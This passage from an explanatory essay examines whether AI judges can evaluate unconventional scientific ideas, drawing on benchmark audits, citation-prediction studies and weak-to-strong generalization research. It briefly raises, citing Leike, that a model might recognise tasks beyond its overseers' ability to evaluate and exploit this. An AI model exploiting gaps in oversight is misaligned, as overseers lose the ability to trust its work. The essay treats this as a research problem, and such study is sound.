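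### When a test contains the expected answer

Software tests are easier to write than formal proofs, but they can reward conformity too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a repair. The repair counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, most of which come from the programmers who originally fixed the fault.

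In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems were not a random sample, so that rate doesn't apply to the others, but the flawed ones found, about 82, alone make up 16% of the whole set. OpenAI had paid professional developers to screen the whole set for unfair tests before releasing it in 2024, which suggests that such flaws are hard to spot.

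For example, suppose a program crashes when a user opens an empty file. The original programmer fixed this by returning an empty list, and a model fixes it by showing a clear error message. If the task, as described, is only to stop the crash, both fixes are correct, but a test that checks for an empty list will reject the model's. The test penalises departure from one programmer's choice, even though popular opinion plays no part. Using it in training would teach the model to guess what that programmer did.

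OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorised the original repair can pass an unfairly narrow test that rejects a different correct solution from another model. The test then lowers h and favours imitation.

A test that is too loose raises f instead. If AlphaEvolve's scoring function had tested each multiplication formula only on matrices of zeros and ones, the search could have returned a formula that works for those matrices but fails for others. Developers can reduce both errors by testing only what the task specifies and by adding many varied cases, but somebody has to decide what the task specifies.

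### Ideas that take months to test

Most research ideas have no test that a computer can run in seconds. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers write one idea each about language models and had a language model generate others on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas on paper, without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

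The same team then had people carry out some of the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea, from a person or the model, and wrote a four-page paper about the results. New reviewers scored the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality (p < 0.05 on each). The AI ideas no longer scored higher overall, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

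An AI judge trained on the first set of reviews would have learned to prefer ideas that looked good on paper but fell short when tested. The experiments corrected that preference, but they took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work for 43 ideas. At that rate, no developer could check the thousands of ideas that a training run would need. Using a model to predict the experimental results would take much less work, but developers would have to establish that its predictions were reliable.

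Opinion also affects how an idea is judged after it has been carried out. Even with results to look at, reviewers still decided how exciting or novel each finished project was. A disappointing result might mean that the idea was bad or that the researcher implemented a good idea badly, and with one researcher per idea, we can't tell which for any single project. Averages over many randomly assigned projects are more trustworthy, because there is no reason to expect that the weaker researchers mostly got the AI ideas.

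### A correct result may not matter

A valid proof doesn't show that a result matters. Lean would accept a proof that a particular 200-digit number is even, but no mathematician would want to read it. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, mathematicians still had to judge whether each one mattered (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A valid proof also doesn't establish who deserves the credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

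Epoch AI relied on people to judge importance. It calls Bloom's choice of 68 problems "highly subjective", and it graded the significance of another collection of open problems by mathematicians' opinions (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Its results therefore combine an external check on correctness with expert consensus on importance. A correct proof in an area that nobody yet values would score nothing on either benchmark.

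Scientists have a similar difficulty when they choose between theories. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn listed five characteristics of a good theory in his essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). A theory should be accurate, meaning its consequences agree with observation, and consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than it was designed to explain. It should also be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated, and fruitful, leading to new discoveries.

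Kuhn argued that scientists can share all five criteria and still disagree, because the criteria are imprecise and can conflict. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun was not more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory until Kepler revised it decades later. It was also inconsistent with the accepted physics of the time, which explained falling stones by their movement towards the centre of the universe. Whether it was simpler depended on what astronomers counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus could explain more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Astronomers could therefore have good reason to accept or reject the theory, depending on whether they cared most about that kind of simplicity or about consistency.

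Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a similar choice in physics. Physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, but in 1887 an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein dropped the ether. At first their theories explained the known data about equally well, so a judge that scored only predictions would have rated them about equal. Einstein's theory later proved more fruitful, for instance by leading to the equivalence of mass and energy.

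The essay warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI gets better at prediction within current theories while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. Its best example is the physician William Farr, who found that cholera deaths in Victorian London were most common in low-lying districts. These districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr blamed harmful vapours that he thought collected there. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted the deaths well, and it would have passed a check against new deaths, even though the theory behind the records was wrong.

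A different comparison exposed the mistake. In 1854 the physician John Snow studied districts where two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses, and one company drew its water from a more polluted stretch of the Thames. He found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 37 among the other's. Neighbouring houses stood at about the same height and shared the same air, so vapours couldn't explain the difference. This was a full external check, but Snow could make it only because he already suspected the water.

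The essay argues that current AI is not designed to make discoveries that require new concepts. The recent mathematical results don't settle this. Disproving a conjecture can overturn what every expert believes, but it leaves the rules of proof unchanged, so an existing proof checker can still verify the disproof. Einstein and Copernicus overturned accepted beliefs too, but they also changed what scientists expected a theory to explain, and no fixed test could have settled in advance which expectations to keep.

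A developer could ask an AI judge to score theories on Kuhn's five criteria, but would have to decide how much weight to give each one. If the judge learned those weights from scientists' past verdicts, it would also learn their preferences. A theory that was simple and fruitful but inconsistent with accepted physics would then score badly if those scientists had cared most about consistency.

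## Can a judge learn from how ideas later fared?

An idea that experts argue about today may be clearly right or wrong in ten years. Developers can therefore train a judge on old ideas, with labels that record what happened to them. Some labels record later opinion, such as how often other papers cited the idea or whether it won a prize. Others record later fact, such as what an experiment found or whether a forecast came true. The two kinds can conflict when, for example, a paper claiming that a drug shrinks tumours is cited 500 times but the tumours keep growing in a later trial. A judge would learn to rate that paper highly from the citations but poorly from the trial result.

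### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained on later opinion, as measured by citations. The researchers made 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics, from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, so the judge couldn't succeed just by picking the older paper or the bigger field. The more cited paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and that gap was at least 30% of its own total.

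The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, it makes eight attempts at each pair, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team used GRPO, which makes better-than-average attempts more likely. This resembles training on mathematics, with citation counts in place of a proof checker.

In testing, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the papers reversed, and must be right both times for the pair to count as correct. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. The table shows results for the largest of the trained Qwen3 models, which has 30 billion parameters.

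| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cited paper, up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More cited paper, 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| More cited biology preprint | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without any special training. The trained judge's lead over it is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Matching a large commercial model is also a much smaller achievement than showing that citations teach something new. The trained judge's improvement over the untrained Qwen3 model is better evidence that they do.

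Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the Qwen3 models' release, so the judge had not simply memorised citation counts. Tong and colleagues also made 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist had written both papers in the same quarter and subfield, and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs, which shows that the judge had not only learned to recognise famous authors or popular fields.

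### Merit or fashion?

The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and it measures impact by citations. In support, it cites David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But this makes the community's verdict the standard, so a judge that correctly disagreed with the community would count as having poor taste.

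Citations carry some information about merit. Researchers who build on a method find out whether it works, and they tend to abandon one that doesn't. Citations after ten years reflect many more of these trials than citations after ten months. But Tong and colleagues labelled the 2025 papers using citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were between 7 and 19 months old. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers usually win recognition later than that. In some pairs, the label may therefore favour a conventional paper even though the more novel one will eventually be cited more, and a judge that agrees with the label is scored as correct.

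Tong and colleagues take the judge's success at predicting online attention as a sign that it has learned something general about what the community values. They also say that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality, so the judge may equally well have learned what people find exciting. The ICLR test, like the novelty benchmarks described earlier, probably excludes many unconventional papers, because the team left out the half whose reviewers disagreed most.

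A judge that sees only titles and abstracts can also rarely check an argument. The two physics papers in the first section would look much the same to it, because the division by zero is in the derivation. In one example, the judge correctly favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its reasons included the topic's relevance, "citation momentum" and the idea that algorithms stay useful for longer. These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they would apply equally if the algorithm didn't work.

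Papers that scientists ignored for years and later found important would help separate merit from popularity. Researchers who study citations call them Sleeping Beauties. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measured delayed recognition in tens of millions of papers over more than a century. It found no clear boundary between Sleeping Beauties and other papers. The most extreme ones became important in disciplines other than their own. Citation models of the time could not predict Sleeping Beauties.

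A developer could pair each Sleeping Beauty with a paper from the same subfield and year that was just as obscure for the first ten years and stayed obscure. A judge that relied on early popularity would get about half of these pairs right. In a second set, each Sleeping Beauty would be paired with a paper that was popular at first and then forgotten, and the same judge would get most of the pairs wrong. A judge that assessed merit should get more than half right in both sets. The developer should include only Sleeping Beauties that evidence has vindicated, because a paper can become popular late without being right. The judge must also not know which papers were later recognized, which might require a model trained only on text written before then.

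Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first, and they leave delayed impact to future work. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a language model on delayed impact.

### Ideas that compete for the judge's approval

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Because ideas are scored only against each other, training reinforces the ones the judge prefers even if all eight are worthless, whereas a proof checker would reject eight failed proofs and give the model nothing to learn from.

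To evaluate the result, three commercial and open models voted on which of two ideas would get more citations. They picked the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea over its untrained version's for 81.5% of 200 papers. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge ran the tournament, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge's training on citations.

Nobody carried out the ideas. In one example, the trained model proposed rewarding a language model for exploring answers to which it assigns low probability. The abstract describes experiments in mathematics, programming and science that confirmed the benefit, but these never took place, so the voting models were comparing invented successes. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas lost their advantage once researchers tested them, which suggests that winning such a vote is weak evidence that an idea is good.

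### Predicting results before they are known

Checking ideas against later experimental results avoids some of these problems, because a result can contradict what everyone believed. In an early test from neuroscience, Luo and colleagues took published abstracts and had language models change the findings while keeping the background and methods. Other models then had to pick the original, and they did better than human experts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider this task easy, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. The background may also help a model choose, because the researchers who wrote the abstract already knew the result.

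Wen and colleagues therefore removed the results. Their system reads descriptions of two AI methods and predicts which will perform better on a majority of three or more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. To keep the system from seeing the results in advance, they used 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method appeared after that date, and they limited the tool's search to papers from before it.

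The system was right on 77% of the pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning. The team describes the 52% as no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as right only if the model gave it in both orders of the pair, so random guessing would score 25%, and the model without fine-tuning may have had more ability than its score suggests.

For a human baseline, five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs about language models. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Because the sample is small, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Using only the judgments of whichever researcher turned out to be most accurate on each topic would have given 60.0% accuracy.

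The labels come from published papers, whose authors usually propose one of the two methods and may have tuned it more carefully than its rival. A judge could then score well by guessing which method was the authors' own. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older method won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas made little difference. They also had a language model suggest 289 other features that might sway the system, such as mathematical complexity. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. So the system relies somewhat on such features, but it is often right even when they point to the wrong idea.

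They also tested the system on 33 pairs from projects that researchers had carried out but never published, which rules out leakage. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

In newer studies, researchers run the experiments themselves instead of relying on published labels. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to machine-learning programs, successfully ran 269 of those changes, and asked five models to predict each new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change in score 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). No model was noticeably more optimistic about its own ideas.

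Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. This doesn't necessarily show timidity about bold ideas, because a good forecaster who can't be sure which promising ideas will be great successes should predict moderate success for all of them. If a forecaster's predictions are correct on average, a line fitted to predictions against outcomes has a slope equal to R², which here is 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too bold.

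A judge can learn to make better predictions from past results, without relying on anyone's opinion of the ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models records from more than 2,600 AI experiments. Within the same research setting, the records raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of untried changes by 0.27, and adding them could help more than switching to a different model.

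Such studies need to compare models with a baseline that predicts no improvement. The one in *TasteVal* (2026) predicts that each experiment will only match the best score so far. Across 1,173 experiments, the baseline's average error was 0.56 of the typical change from one experiment to the next. A model that can't beat the baseline has not shown that it can recognise an improvement in advance.

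### What about results that surprised the experts?

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can tell when experts are wrong. Suppose experts correctly predict the results of 70 out of 100 yes-or-no experiments. One model is right on 67 of those 70 and on 8 of the 30 that experts got wrong. Another is right on 53 of the 70 and 22 of the 30. Both are 75% accurate, better than the experts, but the first repeats 22 of the experts' 30 mistakes, while the second repeats only 8.

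The published totals in Wen and colleagues' comparison are consistent with both possibilities. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and wrong on 23. The system was right on 29 pairs, so it must have been right on at least 7 of the 23 that the majority got wrong, and it could have been right on all of them. If its successes were unrelated to the researchers', it would have been right on about 15 of the 23.

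These pairs aren't a good test of surprise, because the researchers had no strong shared expectation. On average, they sided with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time. If they had voted at random, they would have done so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

The nearest evidence on surprising results is *SciPredict*, in which Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of experts to predict 405 findings in physics, chemistry and biology. The findings came from papers that appeared after March 2025, to keep them out of the models' training data, and the models had no web access. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. Many questions required a number or an explanation, so these scores are not comparable with the accuracies on pairs above.

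The experts also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were also more accurate on results that the experts considered predictable. The models' own ratings were little use, because their accuracy was about 20% whether they called a result predictable or not.

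So the models tended to fail where experts could not foresee the result. But a result can be unpredictable without being surprising. Surprise requires a confident expectation that turns out to be wrong, and a chemist who has no idea which of four catalysts will work best has no such expectation. A direct test would record experts' confident predictions before the experiments, then measure the models' accuracy on the experiments where those predictions were wrong. Sehwag and colleagues' data on confidence might allow such a test, but their results by predictability don't show how well the models predict surprising results.

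### When models share a wrong expectation

Models can also have a consensus of their own. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank experiments by their outcomes, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. They took 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. Agents had up to eight hours per task and could search the web through a monitored service, but the rules forbade looking up the answers.

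Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average correlation with the measured rankings, 0.478, but its safety filter stopped it on 56 of the 100 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 across all 100, and running it for nearly five times as long did not improve its score. In a typical run, an agent ordered 64% of pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Tu and colleagues chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, so agents might do better on ordinary experiments.

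The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute the gap to simple expectations that the agents share, for example that an outcome will keep rising as some property increases, though measurement error might explain part of it.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a panel of agents would help. The correlation between two agents' rankings after allowing for what both owe to the true ranking is

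(0.52 − 0.33²) / (1 − 0.33²) ≈ 0.46.

By the formula for panels given earlier, nine agents whose errors have this correlation are worth about 1.9 independent ones.

In the unpublished experiments, all thirteen agent set-ups ranked ten battery electrolytes accurately by conductivity, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. When the same set-ups ranked eight of those electrolytes by the range of voltages each can withstand, the correlations fell to between −0.55 and 0.07. The set-ups could not have looked up either answer. A judge's good record on one question may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on the next, even when both concern the same electrolytes.

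### Checking machine-written theories against later papers

A prediction about one experiment is easier to score than a theory, which may have many consequences. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested theories against papers that appeared after them. Their system, Theorizer, wrote 2,856 theories about AI and language processing, usually with one or two laws each. It wrote some from the language model's memory and others after reading up to 100 papers. The team asked it for either accurate theories or novel ones.

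For each law, a language model wrote roughly five predictions and stated what would count for or against them. The system then searched for relevant papers from the second half of 2025, after the cut-off for writing the theories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or did neither. The third column of the table leaves out papers that did neither.

| Aim and source of the theories | Laws that later papers tested | Share of evidence in support | Model's own estimate that the law is true |
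|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 515 (45%) | 88% | 79% |
| Accurate, from papers | 467 (51%) | 90% | 83% |
| Novel, from memory | 34 (4%) | 34% | 67% |
| Novel, from papers | 121 (16%) | 61% | 76% |

Theories meant to be novel did worse, but reading the literature first made them much more reliable. The 61% is far above the 2% in the first section's hypothetical set of unconventional claims. It doesn't show that most new theories are right, though, because later papers tested only 16% of these laws. Researchers mostly test what already interests them, so the tested laws were probably the least strange. So opinion affects even this kind of label, because it determines which facts anyone collects.

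Jansen and colleagues point out that negative results often go unpublished, which makes contradictions harder to find. A law may also be true even if no one has tested it. And the labels are based on a language model's reading of the papers, so they could reflect its mistakes.

A developer who chose between these methods by the share of supporting evidence would pick the accurate theories. But many of those theories may contain little that is new. In a sample of 100 laws from the accurate theories based on papers, AI judges found that 36% described an effect absent from the papers Theorizer had read. For the novel theories based on papers, the figure was 90%.

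The model's own estimates were too cautious about the accurate theories and too confident about the novel ones. Among the theories based on papers, its average estimate was 7 percentage points lower for the novel ones than for the accurate ones, while the support was 29 points lower. These averages don't show whether the model gave higher estimates to the novel laws that turned out to be right, as a judge of unconventional ideas would need to.

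Developers can use later facts to train a judge to tell right claims from wrong ones, by scoring its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. In the first section's example, with 20 right claims among 1,000, the judge with some discernment was less accurate than one that rejected everything. Suppose the discerning judge gives the 112 claims it accepted a 12.5% chance of being right and the others 0.7%, while the other judge gives every claim 2%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The discerning judge scores 0.0182 and the other 0.0196, so the discerning judge does better even though it rates no claim as probably true.

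## Can a judge come to see further than the people who trained it?

Later evidence can correct a judge only on questions that someone has tested. On other questions the labels still come from people, so the judge can do better than those people only if it has some way to improve on their labels. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described one way in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. A person called Hugh rates actions proposed by an AI system called Arthur. Before rating an action, Hugh can think for a long time and ask Arthur for help, so his rating is better than a quick one he makes alone. Arthur trains on these ratings and becomes a better adviser, which improves the next ratings. Hugh only has to rate a random sample of actions, because a model can learn to predict the rest. Christiano expected the process to continue until technology, rather than Hugh's ability,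 set the limit.

The proposal depends on work being easier to check than to produce. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this is true in many fields. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once someone points to the line. Leike describes a process in which people evaluate the easiest tasks unaided, then use assistants trained on those tasks to evaluate harder ones, and so on. In one experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

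The main objection is that mistakes shared by the overseer and the assistant pass along the chain. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, though a bacterium turned out to cause many of them. Suppose Hugh is a doctor in 1975 who gives low ratings to any report suggesting that an infection causes ulcers, and his AI assistant, Arthur, learns from these ratings. When Hugh next asks for help with such a report, Arthur lists reasons why it must be wrong. Hugh becomes more confident, even though Arthur is repeating an opinion learned from him.

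The chain can still look like a success. Suppose a judge starts out wrong on 20% of questions, sharing its overseers' mistakes on 5% and making its own on the other 15%. If each round of training halves its own errors and leaves the shared ones unchanged, the judge is wrong on about 6% of questions after four rounds, but it appears wrong on less than 1% when tested against its overseers' opinions.

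Errors can also accumulate from one round to the next when models produce their own training signals, as Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*. Leike worries about how to know when to trust the assistant, since at the higher levels it does work that nobody can evaluate directly. A model might recognise that a task is beyond its overseers' ability to evaluate and exploit this. He calls the problem a core unsolved part of the approach.

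### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In 2023, a team at OpenAI tested whether a model can outgrow a supervisor that knows less than it does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

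performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years before GPT-4. But on the task of predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. That task is the closest of the three to training a judge. (The third was solving chess puzzles.)

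Burns and colleagues also tried a chain like Christiano's, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. It helped in chess, where a student learned much more from a supervisor close to its own size than from a much smaller one. It helped slightly in preliminary tests on language tasks, and did not help with predicting preferences.

A student can do better than its supervisor because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose the supervisor's labels are right 80% of the time, and the student sees 11 labeled examples of each kind of question. If the mistakes are random, most of the 11 labels are right for about 99% of the kinds, by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's theorem, so a student that learns the most common label for each kind will be right far more often than the supervisor. But if the supervisor is always wrong about one kind of question in five, all 11 labels for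 that kind repeat the same mistake, and the student learns it.

Burns and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with science questions. They built supervisors that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could imitate them perfectly. These students were little more accurate than their supervisors. When the team instead trained students on correct labels with some flipped at random, to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than their labels. When the team added random mistakes to an imitable supervisor's labels, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the mistakes were added, because it removed the random mistakes but kept the supervisor's own. By this account, weak-to-strong training should correct careless raters much better than it corrects a mistaken consensus.

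However, larger students in the main experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Their students had probably learned little about how a small model errs, whereas a future model will probably have learned a lot about what people think. A popular misconception may be among the easiest errors for it to imitate, because the misconception will have appeared thousands of times in its training data.

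The team's most effective remedy on language tasks was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student's own answers are already more accurate than its supervisor's. A student trained on the medical textbooks of 1975 would become more confident in the mistaken belief that stress causes ulcers.

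Burns and colleagues looked separately at questions the supervisor got wrong, and found that the confidence reward made students copy fewer of those mistakes. But the supervisor was a single small model that made mistakes because it lacked ability. They did not test mistakes that most people make, let alone ones that most experts make.

### Which systematic errors does a student copy?

Later mathematical work shows that a student can sometimes avoid its teacher's systematic errors too. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified kind of network and found that students could improve on teachers whose errors came mainly from bias, as well as on those whose errors came mainly from noise. In some cases the student learned at the best possible rate even though more data never reduced the teacher's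 error. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions under which the student's error varies with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also found conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

Whether a student inherits its supervisor's errors depends on whether it can represent them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that learn linearly, meaning that training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels produces the same mixture of the students each supervisor would produce alone. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when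 the largest errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they don't. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) likewise finds that a student copies its teacher's errors one for one within the part of the problem it learns, and that the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform.

A language model can represent popular opinion, so it is in a poor position to filter it out. A different background from its supervisor's might help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%, and explains that each knows things the other doesn't. If both had learned from the same textbooks, they would have less to offer each other.

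One might hope that the student's disagreements with its supervisor would at least show how much it has improved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a family of results of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε),

where ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the disagreement 0.12 and the remainder 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. But these results often assume that the true answer is among those the student could learn to give. Without some such assumption, a student can disagree with its teacher simply because it is wrong.

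Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two supervisors label a quantity 7 and 9. The true value could be 8, with errors of −1 and +1, or 3, with errors of +4 and +6. The labels are the same in both cases, so there is no way to tell from them which is correct. Li and Cai prove a version of this for weak-to-strong training. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels, but a model trained on a given supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any method without correct labels will misjudge which has happened at least half the time in at least one of the two situations, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

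A developer therefore needs some labels that are known to be right, which Li and Cai call anchors. Encouragingly, they find that the number of anchors needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many quantities the supervisors' labels leave unresolved, which is always less than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. If something similar held for real language models, which don't learn linearly, a fairly small set of externally checked answers could correct a much larger body of opinion.

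Those answers would have to include the right kind of case. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand in pasture and most camels in desert. A weak teacher may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in the desert. If such unusual photographs make up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the photographs it labels, the student does better than the teacher once it has enough labels. Otherwise, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares.

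A judge of unconventional ideas could easily face such a mismatch. Its teacher may have learned from ordinary papers, where claims that contradict the textbooks are nearly always wrong, and then have to label a collection chosen for its bold claims. Liu and colleagues got consistent improvements across ten pairs of models in image tasks by retraining the student only on the examples it was most confident about. This might backfire for unconventional ideas, because the student may be most confident about claims that fit accepted opinion.

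### Finding labels that fit together

If human labels carry human mistakes, a developer could do without them and rely on what the model has already learned from its reading. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presented a method that searches for a set of labels that the base model finds coherent. To measure this, the method shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability that it gives to the label on the remaining claim. It does this for each claim in turn. The score of the whole set is

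α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight that the developer chooses. The developer also supplies a simple rule about contradictions, such as that two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their answers differ. Without such a rule, the method might label every claim "true", which is very predictable and useless.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks another claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" is already labeled true, and the search also labels "5 + 5 = 10" true. The two claims contradict each other, so the method compares the consistent ways to label them and keeps the one that scores best. It accepts changes that raise the overall score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps the search recover from bad early labels. Even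 when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

Llama models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels at checking school mathematics and at TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on human raters' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless answer. The team also trained a reward model for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without human preference labels. It scored 75.0% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

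The method can only find concepts that the model already has. The team made pairs of poems and privately decided that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. When the method was asked only which poem was better, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours the sun. The method could fail in the same way to find an original standard of merit.

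A judge of unconventional ideas needs the most coherent set of labels to be the true one, not just the prevailing one. Consider four claims about ulcers: that stress causes them, that bacteria can't live in the stomach, that antibiotics don't help, and that reducing acid is the only lasting treatment. Labeling all four "true" gives a coherent theory, and so does labeling all four "false". Suppose a base model has read only medical texts from before 1980. Under the accepted theory, it might give each label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, for a total of 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Under the bacterial theory, it might give each label 0.6, for a total of −2.04. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the search would choose the accepted theory for its higher total.

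Of the method's tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing it against a mistaken majority, because many people believe the wrong answers. But reference works and experts generally correct these misconceptions, and the model was trained on those corrections too. The result therefore shows that the method can favor informed opinion over popular opinion, but not that it could favor a few researchers' view over the textbooks.

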